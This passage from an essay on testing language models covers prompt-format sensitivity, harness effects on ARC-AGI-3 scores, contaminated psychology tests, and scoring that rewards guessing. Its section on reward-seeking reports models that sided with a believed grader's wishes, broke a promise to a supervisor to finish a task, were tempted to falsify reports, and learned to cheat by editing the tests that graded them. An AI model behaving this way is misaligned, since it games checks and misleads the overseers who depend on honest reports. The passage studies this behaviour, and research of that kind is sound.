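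The tester also decides whether each item starts a new session or follows the earlier ones, a choice that shifted GPT-4's personality scores by about a standard deviation. Tools such as a code interpreter may be on or off. A program then has to find the answer in the reply. If the correct answer is "shoe", a program that only searches for that word would mark "not a shoe but a sock" as correct.

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Melanie Sclar and colleagues isolated the effect of the template by changing only details few people would notice, such as capital letters, colons and line breaks. In the most extreme case, the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B on one task differed by 76 percentage points between formats. The median gap between the best and worst formats was about 7.5 points. A format that worked well for one model often worked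 poorly for another, so giving every model the same prompt does not guarantee a fair comparison.

Later studies found a similar effect but disagreed about its cause. In 2024, Jia He and colleagues gave models the same content in plain text and in three common layouts for structured data. GPT-3.5's results on translating code varied by up to 40%, while GPT-4's were steadier. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Andong Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 templates and concluded that much of the apparent sensitivity came from rigid scoring. One template might lead a model to write "shoe" and another "footwear, such as a shoe", and a strict program would accept only the first. When a second language model judged the answers by their meaning, the differences between templates shrank considerably.

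If Hua and colleagues are right, better scoring would remove much of the problem for short questions. It would not help with a task that takes hundreds of moves, where the harness also determines what the model can learn from its earlier attempts.

### A test without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded, released such a test in March 2026. ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small puzzle games, or "environments", that measure how efficiently a person or an AI system learns something new. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games have "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals".

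The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use up to five keys, an undo action and a click on any cell. After each move the grid changes, and the player has to work out what the controls do and what completes a level. To keep learned knowledge out, the designers used no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and avoided conventions such as green for "go".

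Every model received the same system prompt, which began, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It then explained that the model should reply with an action, that the harness would execute the last action in the reply, and that the whole reply would carry over to the next turn.

These sentences inform the model that the game can be won and that its choices affect whether it wins, but not how to win any particular game. Given only a grid of numbers, a model might describe it or look for a pattern to continue, whereas a model told that it is playing a game can look for a piece it controls, obstacles and a target.

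The word "game" in the prompt may also mislead models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes models that mistook the environments for Tetris, Frogger and other well-known games. GPT-5.5 thought one puzzle about combining keys was Breakout and wasted moves on that theory. ARC Prize blamed the models' training data, but reading "You are playing a game" could also lead a model to think of familiar games. Running the same puzzles without that word would show how much it contributes.

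A model can also recognise a test from its layout when the prompt doesn't identify it. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on an earlier version of the benchmark, the prompt included neither the benchmark's name nor the colour each number stood for. The model still wrote the correct code, "Green (3)", in its reasoning. ARC Prize concluded that the model's training had included a good deal of ARC material.

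The rule for extracting answers can also cause errors. According to ARC Prize's *benchmarking agent* guide, the harness accepts free text containing the name of an available action. If the harness executes the last action named, it will wrongly select ACTION5 when a model writes "ACTION3 is safer than ACTION5."

### What people were told, shown and paid

To set a human standard, the foundation tested nearly 500 members of the public in San Francisco. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people and models received "identical information", including the same "system prompt" and a list of available actions. Nobody mentioned ARC Prize or AI to the participants, which removed some obvious demand characteristics. But the two kinds of subject still met the games in different conditions:

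| | People | Models at launch |
|---|---|---|
| What they saw | A coloured grid on a screen | The grid as text |
| How they moved | Buttons and a keyboard | Naming an action in a reply |
| What they kept between moves | Their own memory, with no scratch pad | Their visible replies |
| Limit | About 20 minutes a game, 30 at most | Five times the typical human number of moves on each level |
| Reward | $115–$140 a session, plus $5 per game solved | None |

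Someone who earns $5 for each game solved knows from the payment that every game has a solution, regardless of the written instructions. In ARC Prize's testing, a few people gave up quickly on hard games and moved on to easier ones, which was a reasonable way to collect the bonuses. ARC Prize thought they had misunderstood the incentive and excluded their sessions, but a model that misunderstands the task keeps its low score.

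The first level of each game is deliberately easy so that, like a practice item, it teaches the player the basic controls without words. If fewer than two of about ten people solved a game, the designers watched recordings to see where players got stuck, then revised the game. This is good test design, but it removes confusions that people had and may leave those that a model would have.

An easy first level can also mislead a model about a game's rules. Claude Opus 4.7 solved the first level of one game in 37 moves while wrongly believing that a click teleported its piece. The level was easy enough for this theory to work, but the second level required pushing pieces and matching shapes, and the model never recovered.

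ARC Prize's statement that humans score 100% means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical participant did. The foundation's figures for the 25 public games show 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game solved it, while only two of 14 solved another, BP35.

The scoring key rewards saving moves, a rule that players have to guess. A model's score for a level is (h/a)², where h is the median number of moves among people who completed it and a is the number the model used, with a small bonus for beating people. A model that takes twice as many moves as the median person scores 25%, and one that takes five times as many scores 4%. Later levels count for more. Neither the launch prompt nor the $5 bonus mentions saving moves. Some participants apparently guessed that it mattered, since they restarted levels they had already worked out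 in order to solve them more efficiently.

### From 0% to 97% on one game

The best models scored below 1% at launch. Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok-4.20 0.10%.

Before the launch, ARC Prize had asked outside researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games. A Duke University team's harness let the model run Python code to search and process the record of its own moves. This harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a game called TR87, but the model scored 0% on BP35 with or without it.

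The foundation concluded that reading the grid as text could not be what held the models back, because Opus 4.6 had scored almost perfectly on TR87 through the same interface. This doesn't quite follow, since the Duke harness let the model analyse past grids with code, which may have helped it see what was on them.

The other conclusion was that gains from a specially built harness do not carry over to unfamiliar games. BP35 supports this, although that game was also one of the hardest for people. TR87 is evidence against it, because the harness evidently helped with that game even though it was not among the three the researchers had worked with.

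ARC Prize decided to keep harnesses off its official leaderboard because it expects that future systems with human-level general intelligence will not need "task-specific external handholding". But the official condition also relied on software that turned pictures into text, extracted actions and controlled what the model could still see. The *ARC-AGI-3* report calls this condition "no harness", though by September the foundation was calling it the "Standard harness".

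### What the official harness threw away

In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. This was a record at the time, but The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called it "scandalous" for a model that could solve open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the low score to the test harness.

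The official harness kept GPT-5.6 Sol's replies, as described in the prompt, but discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model had access to its past moves but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, that limit leaves room for only about 42 grids, while games can run to hundreds of moves.

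OpenAI changed two settings, one to retain the model's private reasoning between moves and the other, called compaction, to summarise older parts of the conversation instead of deleting them. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the same games.

OpenAI had an interest in the result because it sells the interface that provides these settings and recommends it in the same post. But its account of the harness also casts doubt on ARC Prize's earlier diagnosis, which listed failure to learn from a solved level among the weaknesses of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. A model that loses its reasoning after every move will struggle to learn from a solved level, whatever its abilities.

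The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet responded by ruling out harnesses that were "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contained knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that a company offers to all its customers, provided that testers reported the settings and the cost. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies created "a potential parity issue".

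A harness called Schema belongs to the first kind. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe it in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It requires the model to write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and plan with it. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, Schema reached 99% on the public games without any change to the models. Part of the score came from second attempts, because Zeng and colleagues used the stronger model to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result.

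### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In September 2026, the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two ways on the 55 "semi-private" games, which it keeps off the web. The Standard harness let the model carry forward notes of its choice. The Provider Adapter used OpenAI's own features for preserving private reasoning and compacting long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort:

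| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning before each move hardly affected the model's score with the adapter. It had a large but irregular effect with the Standard harness, where the model scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning has to think in its visible replies, which the harness keeps.

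The bottom row also suggests that preserved reasoning doesn't fully explain the higher scores. A model that does no private reasoning should have none to preserve, yet the adapter raised its score by more than 60 points. Compaction, or some other difference in how the adapter handles a long conversation, must have helped a lot at that setting.

The better apparatus also cost less. The 62.7% run cost $26,098, or about $475 a game, and the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 a game. The human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

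OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The model and the harness together produced both of Astra's scores, although The Next Web credited only the harness in its headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 38.3% with the same two features in July. OpenAI ran that test itself, on the public games, so the comparison is rough, but the harness alone clearly does not produce a score near 100%.

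The foundation now reports results from both harnesses and labels each one. It still uses the Standard harness to compare companies through a shared interface, and uses the adapter to show how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. By default, neither gives the model extra tools such as code execution.

### Added intelligence or missing memory

ARC Prize originally worried that a harness could contain the intelligence the test is supposed to measure. The foundation demonstrated this by releasing a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves, a result no one would credit to the model. Schema is a less extreme case. The models wrote the programs, but people had already decided that the models should approach an unfamiliar game by writing and testing a program, much as researchers had decided which columns to include for BACON. Human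 participants at the testing centre get no such advice.

OpenAI's case also rests on a comparison with human players. Nobody erases a person's thoughts after each key press, so a harness that does this to a model adds a demand that people never face. A bare interface also favours models that write good notes. Astra's notes were unusually compact. One of them, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", recorded the time, the player's position and that it was carrying nothing. Keeping such records is a useful skill, but it is different from working out how a game functions, and the human testers had no scratch pad.

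The evidence favours OpenAI on retained reasoning. The feature contains no knowledge of the games, OpenAI developed it for ordinary use, and people have an obvious equivalent. Replayed human moves meet none of these conditions, so Chollet's distinction between custom and general-purpose features separates the two well.

It works less well for cases in between, such as a code interpreter, which is also a general-purpose feature. When Astra had one, in a harness called PRO-LONG, it wrote maze solvers and small software libraries for individual games. ARC Prize points out that its human testers had nothing similar, and it treats such results as the joint performance of a model and its tools. Compaction is also an imperfect match for human memory, because it gives a model a written summary of a long game, while people have to rely on what they remember. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize aims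 for "the exact same testing procedure" for people and AI, but the same procedure can leave them with different amounts of memory, so giving them equal memory may require different procedures.

Results from late 2026 show that the choice also affects which model scores highest. In November, ARC Prize's results list gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.7% and Gemini 4 Argon 97.5%. The figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon match the adapter scores in a December article by Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The article also gives scores for the Standard harness, where models have to keep their own notes. On that harness, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3%, and Gemini 4 Argon has 49.8%.

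The foundation has also become more interested in harnesses. Faisal reports that in December it gave first place in its annual paper competition to Alexis Fox and coauthors for a system that keeps a full history of a game and lets the model search it with code. Fox had also worked on the Duke harness. In the spring, the foundation had cited that harness's failure on BP35 as a reason to keep harnesses off its official leaderboard.

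## How training passes a test's flawed reasoning on to AI systems

When a harness replays human moves, the source of the moves is obvious, so nobody credits the model. Training can put answers inside the model, where their origin is much harder to trace. An engineer may build a system to pass one particular test. A model may learn published test items from its training text, along with the mistakes people usually make on them. Developers may favour models that score well under a rule that rewards guessing. After a grader has rewarded a model thousands of times, the model may come to aim at whatever the grader rewards. The evidence is much stronger for some of these routes than for others.

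### A robot that touches its forehead

In the mirror test, an experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and then shows the subject a mirror. If the subject reaches for its own forehead and not for the reflection, the experimenter concludes that it recognises itself.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman imagine an engineer who hears about the mirror test and programs a robot with one rule, which is to move its arm to its forehead if a red dot is in view. The robot passes. The engineer then argues that either the robot recognises itself or the mirror test does not work for people.

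Neither conclusion follows. A result is evidence of an ability only if it is more likely when the subject has the ability than when it does not. Nobody has taught the child to touch her forehead when she sees a dot, so she would be unlikely to do it without realising whose face was in the mirror. The engineer's rule makes the robot touch its forehead whenever it sees a dot, even one on a wall. The robot is therefore certain to pass whether or not it recognises itself, and its success is not evidence of self-recognition.

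Hu, Sosa and Ullman use the robot to separate whether a system gives the same answers as people from whether it reaches them in the same way. They think much of the dispute over theory of mind in language models comes from confusing the two. Favourable studies mostly show that models give the same answers as people on standard stories, while unfavourable ones use altered stories as evidence that the models reach their answers differently, so both can be right.

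The robot is a thought experiment, so it shows only that a pass can be meaningless. A company could get a similar result by training its model on new test items as they appear, without writing such a rule.

### Famous problems and new ones

Psychologists have published their tests for decades, along with the right answers and long discussions of the wrong ones. A language model can learn all of this from its training text. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites several early studies that gave such tests to language models. In one, from 2023, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave GPT-3 a battery of tests from cognitive psychology. Another study from that year found that GPT-3.5 had some well-known human biases, such as letting an irrelevant number distort an estimate. A third found that larger OpenAI models made fewer errors on such tests, and that GPT-4 answered more than 90% correctly.

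Those improvements could come from better reasoning or from greater familiarity with the tests. Researchers try to tell which by changing the items. In 2024, Bowen Jiang and colleagues altered well-known problems, including conjunction-fallacy problems like the Linda problem, by changing names, adding celebrities and inserting irrelevant details. According to Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, the results showed "token bias", meaning the models' answers depended on the particular words used.

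*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) found the same with stronger models. The researchers tested models from eight companies, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models averaged 96% on 50 textbook probability exercises but 59% on 20 problems with counterintuitive answers. They were almost perfect on most of the classic paradoxes in their usual wording. When the researchers told a different story with the same structure, accuracy fell by more than 20% on average.

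One of their problems changes the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. Switching wins the car two times out of three. In the new version, the doors hide a car and two sheep, and the contestant wants the "golden" sheep, whose billionaire owner will pay a great deal for it. The host, who does not know that this sheep is special, opens an unchosen door with a sheep behind it, choosing at random if both have one, and reveals the ordinary sheep.

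| Behind the chosen door | Chance at the start | Chance that the host then shows the ordinary sheep | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Car | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Ordinary sheep | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is twice as likely as the second, so the contestant already has the golden sheep two times out of three and should not switch. Several models gave the famous answer, "switch".

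Avena and colleagues conclude that the models are not yet genuine probabilistic reasoners. That goes further than their evidence, because they used a small number of problems and had no human comparison group. People who know the Monty Hall puzzle might make the same mistake. Some models also recognised the original puzzles in the disguised versions, so the comparison may understate how much familiarity helps.

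Malek and colleagues made famous puzzles easier instead of disguising them. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all end up the same colour. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13 they can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon. The researchers also rewrote 64 of the easy versions with a new setting, such as football fans who change teams. The percentages of correct answers on these 64 puzzles were:

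| Model | Famous puzzle | Easy version | Easy version in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models in this comparison did better when the easy puzzle no longer looked like the famous one, so inability to solve easy puzzles cannot explain all of their errors. The score of OpenAI's o3 did not drop on this subset, but it fell from 88% to 74% on the full set of 97 puzzles.

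A cooperative reader who sees a famous puzzle with one number changed might also go wrong, by suspecting a typing error and answering the question they think the writer meant. But some models reproduced the original solution almost word for word without acknowledging any difference, which looks more like recall than a considered guess about what the writer meant. Even when o1 correctly answered that the chameleons could all turn the same colour, it used the algebra from the original puzzle and never mentioned the simple pairing.

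### New cards for Wason's task

In the psychologist Peter Wason's card task, each card has a number on one side and a letter on the other. People see four cards, including 7, D and d, and must choose which to turn over to check the rule that a card with an odd number on one side has an uppercase letter on the other. The right choice is 7 and d, because only an odd number paired with a lowercase letter would break the rule. Fewer than 10% of people get this right, and many choose 7 and D. People do much better with a rule about what someone must do, such as "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves."

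Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote 160 new problems of this kind, half with each type of rule. With no worked examples, some of the models' scores were:

| Model | Rules about what someone must do | Arbitrary rules |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.8% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5% | 52.5% |
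| OLMo 2 32B | 36.2% | 21.2% |

All nine models in the study did better with rules about what someone must do, as people do. Many of their errors also resembled matching bias, the human habit of choosing the cards that a rule mentions even when the rule contains a "not". With rules about what someone must do, OLMo 2 always chose the card that could reveal a broken second half of the rule when the rule named that card, but only 25% of the time when it did not.

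The models may have picked up these habits from human writing, but Abe and colleagues did not trace where they came from. A rule about gloves also makes the task clearer, since the point is clearly to catch a nurse who breaks it. Although the problems are new, they all have Wason's form, so a model could apply a published method for solving them. The researchers did not set out to compare their problems with the published originals.

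A model can benefit from test writers' habits without having seen a particular item. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) examined MNLI, a benchmark in which the model decides how one sentence relates to another. Deleting the nouns should make this very hard, yet models still do well. The researchers wrote new items, some in MNLI's style and some without its usual verbal cues. With the nouns deleted, eight models kept 50% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the MNLI-style items and 37% to 57% on the items without those cues. They did nearly as well on the new MNLI-style items as on the real ones, which suggests that they relied on shared cues more than on memorised answers. One person labelled most of the new items, so the exact figures are uncertain.

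Together these studies show that models often do better, and sometimes worse, because an item resembles a published one. They do not identify which items a model has memorised, because that would require access to its training data.

### Why guessing pays

Scoring rules can pass on a different flaw. Most exams give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so students learn to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the same incentive helps explain why language models state falsehoods with confidence. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

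Suppose a model's best answer has a probability p of being right. Under the usual rule, the average score for giving that answer is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

while "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing therefore wins whenever there is any chance of being right. Even a birthday picked at random earns about 1/365 of a point on average.

Now suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold the tester chooses. The average score for answering becomes

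p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper gives this penalty as 2, which does not fit its own formula.) A model that is 60% confident would then average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 by answering, so it should say that it doesn't know. Under the usual rule, the same answer would average +0.6.

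Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but perhaps less than it would give a fair answer containing a falsehood.

The derivation proves which answer earns more points, but not that benchmarks make models bluff. Benchmarks would have that effect only if developers train or select models to raise these scores and the models carry the habit over to ordinary conversations. Both seem likely, but testing them would require training similar models under different scoring rules and comparing the results. Other pressures can make models more cautious instead, as GPT-4's noncommittal answers in the faux pas test suggest.

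Scoring cannot be the only cause of such falsehoods either. Kalai and colleagues also argue that a base model will make errors before anyone rewards it for answers, because some facts follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

### Learning to serve the grader

Suppose an automatic grader accepts only "shoe" for the item about hands and gloves. A model trained with this grader might learn to complete analogies, or it might learn to predict which answers graders accept. It would write "shoe" either way, so nobody could tell from its score which it had learned.

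Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call the second habit "reward-seeking" in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They define it as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They measured it by changing those beliefs and observing what the model did.

They could have simply stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model might recognise this as a test and do what it thinks the evaluator wants. In one example, a model chose the users' preference over the grader's on the grounds that graders would reward it for doing so. The researchers therefore trained the models on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. The steps were:

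1. One copy of a model learns from these documents that OpenAI's grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and that users prefer single ones.
2. A second copy learns the reverse.
3. Both copies write code for the same tasks, without any reminder of the documents. The choice of quotation marks makes no difference to how the code runs.
4. The researchers subtract the second copy's rate of double quotation marks from the first copy's. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

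The documents had to describe a conflict between the grader's preferences and someone else's. In early trials, when the documents described only one party's preference, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing, so following the grader could have been a way of pleasing users.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models they had trained, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the intended party, although the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of the four tests. They then applied it to four snapshots of o3 without safety training, taken during reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards outputs a grader scores highly. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while preferences between the other parties changed much less.

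Another experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then could complete its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and leaders who demanded honesty. The other set reversed these roles. The models broke their promise at these rates:

| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
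|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A tester who saw only the last column would have judged the late snapshot more honest than the early one. The other column shows how much that honesty depended on the model's beliefs about the grader. The researchers found a similar pattern on a task that tempted the model to falsify reports.

This is good evidence that the late snapshot was more sensitive to the grader's supposed wishes, but it comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks. On some of the coding tests, the increase was small or uncertain. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. Both sets of documents made the early snapshot break far fewer promises, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. The researchers had to adjust the method extensively to get reliable results, so if it found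 no reward-seeking in a new model, the method might have failed.

Results from two other models make it more plausible that training causes the habit. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained both models on coding tasks, where they learned to cheat by editing the tests that graded them. Højmark and colleagues compared each with its original version on a choice between two equivalent ways of writing code. The average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. This suggests that training against a grader can produce reward-seeking, though the amount varies widely.

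Orne's volunteers also tried to work out what an experimenter wanted, usually from cues in the laboratory. A model may acquire expectations about what testers want during training and apply them even when a tester has given no cues. But a wrong answer that follows a hint is not always an attempt to please. When Avena and colleagues added a user's mistaken opinion to their probability problems, accuracy fell by 11% in relative terms if the user gave only an answer, and by 34% if the user gave an explanation taken from another model's earlier mistake. The larger drop suggests that plausible arguments also misled the models.

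### Removing an error by training

Training can also weaken a human-like error. In another of Wason's tasks, from 1960, people were told that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and proposed other sets of three to discover it. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who suspected "even numbers going up by two" might try 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule. Trying 1-2-3 would reveal the mistake, because it fits the real rule but not the guess. Only 6 of Wason's 29 subjects got the rule right the first time they announced it. Those six had tried more often than the others to contradict their own guesses.

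*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on a version with many different rules. These models too mostly proposed numbers that fitted their current guess, a habit known as confirmation bias. Among models that reason before answering, prompts to consider opposites or to work out two complementary rules raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%.

The researchers then trained two Qwen3 models on examples of their own behaviour under the "opposites" prompt, leaving out the prompt itself. The trained models solved new number problems about as well without the prompt as they had with it. They also improved on a different task, working out which objects switch on a machine, though less than they did when prompted to think in opposites. The models had therefore learned something they could use beyond the task they were trained on, whereas training on a test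 can teach a system only how to pass that test. The robot's rule about red dots, for example, would not help it with any other test of self-recognition.

Some of the benefit carried over to mathematics. When told that an answer was wrong and allowed up to five more attempts, the smaller model eventually solved 60% of the problems from a 2025 competition, up from 33% before the training. The larger model's gains were not statistically significant.

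Jhaveri and colleagues did not establish that the models had inherited the habit from people. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) lists three possible sources of human-like biases: the training text, the design of the network, and human raters who prefer biased answers. The habit is also not always a mistake, because trying numbers that fit a guess can disprove it if the real rule is narrower. Qwen3-32B solved 41% of problems with its reasoning switched on and 33% with it off, even though it made proportionally fewer attempts to contradict its own guesses with reasoning on. This bias is therefore only one of the things that determine success.

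Song and colleagues warn that a bias that disappears in one setting often returns in another, and that a remedy for one bias may not work for others. Huang and colleagues found that prompts warning three models against mental shortcuts greatly reduced their tendency to pick the first option in a list, but made their judgements on problems about probability and decisions slightly worse. Directly adjusting the internal activity of two of the models reduced biased answers by 26% to 32%. For one of them, Qwen2.5-72B, correcting the judgement biases in this way lowered its scores on tests of other abilities by up to 19 percentage points.

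## Test designs that make the framing explicit and comparable

Developers can train a model to do better on a test, but testers can also change the test. Researchers disagree about how much of a human test to keep, though they recommend many of the same precautions.

### Three positions on human tests

The most radical proposal is to replace human tests with new ones designed for AI. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues, 2025) argues that psychologists calibrate each test to a particular population, and that its scores may mean something else outside that population. For example, if sixth-graders took a university mathematics exam, their scores might mostly reflect how well they could secretly use a phone. The paper compares a language model's personality score to a reading from a heart-rate monitor on a robot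 arm. The monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

A human-looking score doesn't show that a test works on a model. On one Big Five questionnaire, human averages range from 2.89 to 3.66 on a five-point scale. A model that gives the same answer to every item scores 3 on every trait, within that range, because ordinary and reverse-keyed items cancel out. Sühr and colleagues want researchers to look instead for the traits on which models really differ, which might exclude anxiety and include some that no person has.

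An AI-specific test would also need a population, and it is unclear what a representative sample of models would be. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models in 2025, many of them variants of a few originals. Sühr and colleagues' argument is milder than their title, since they would accept a human test recalibrated for models.

The second position is to adapt human tests under stated requirements. Ivanova asks testers to give people and models the same instructions, examples and feedback, or to explain why these differ. *Is Machine Psychology here?* (Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues, 2024) draws seven requirements from psychology's testing standards and applies them to 25 language-model studies from 2022 and 2023.

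| Requirement | What the 25 studies did |
|---|---|
| Scores are stable across repetitions and rewordings | Several varied the order of the answer options, but only one found evidence of stability that way |
| Evidence supports the interpretation of the scores | Most gave none |
| The format suits the subject | All made an appropriate effort |
| The subject has not seen the items | Nine changed the items, and one of those checked that the new ones still worked |
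| The test is valid for every model compared | Ten compared models, and one checked this thoroughly |
| Translations are valid | Two used more than one language, and one of those used validated translations |
| Others can repeat the test | Two met this fully; many relied on commercial models that might disappear |

No study had evidence for all seven, even though Löhn and colleagues gave full marks for any evidence at all. They advise against comparing people's and models' scores for now, which is close to the first position.

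The third position is to validate each use separately. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) proposes a "dual-validity" framework, which covers both what a score means and whether an experiment supports causal conclusions. The evidence required depends on the claim. A researcher who uses a model to find anxious passages in diaries mainly has to show that its labels are accurate and reliable. To claim that the model itself behaves anxiously, the researcher also needs evidence that the score measures something like anxiety. Using the model to simulate anxious people requires a match with human data, and using it to explain human anxiety requires evidence about its internal processes.

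*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) sets out six stages: define the claim, validate the test, design the experiment, document how it runs, analyse the results, and limit the conclusions to what they support. Under this workflow, a researcher who measures how neatly a model organises its replies should call the result a "response-organization tendency" rather than conscientiousness, unless they have shown that the measure is equivalent in people and models.

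The third position fits best with the principle that validity depends on how a score is interpreted. It also helps decide between the other two. A company choosing a chatbot may be better off with an AI-specific test, while a psychologist who wants to know whether models make the same mistakes as people has to give them comparable tasks. But Lin presents the workflow in a tutorial with an invented example and no data, which does not show that following it makes a study's conclusions more reliable. Some of the individual techniques have been tried.

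### The same instructions and practice

Researchers can match instructions by generating the human and model versions of a test from a single file. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 258 published experiments. Each file holds the instructions, items and response options, and software turns it into a web page for people and a prompt for models. An AI agent drafts the file, then a researcher compares the result with the original experiment and requests corrections. The whole process takes about an hour.

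To check the conversions, Wu and colleagues had 521 people take 15 of the experiments on the new web pages. These people's average answers agreed well with those of the original participants (R² = 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the conversion does not seem to have spoiled the experiments for people. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average answers agreed less well (R² = 0.62). The new participants saw only the web page, not the prompt, so the prompt could still frame the task differently for a model.

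It is often impossible to give people and models exactly the same test. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) gave 50 people and a set of models matching instructions, but the people played a graphical game and the models played a text version. A similar difference remained in ARC-AGI-3 despite its shared prompt.

When test conditions differ between people and models, testers can at least list the differences. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists them for 13 tasks given to 54 models. When the task was to repeat nine digits in order, the models' accuracy was 75% and people's was 33%. This is not evidence that the models have better memory, because the digits stayed in their prompt, a difference the list includes. The list also shows that the models had no practice on another memory task, which could have put them at a disadvantage.

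### Checks on how the subject understood the task

Researchers routinely check whether people have understood their instructions. In *A Cracked Mirror* (2026), an experiment in which people chatted with language models, participants had two minutes to answer two questions about the task. Those who failed read the instructions again, and those who failed twice could not continue.

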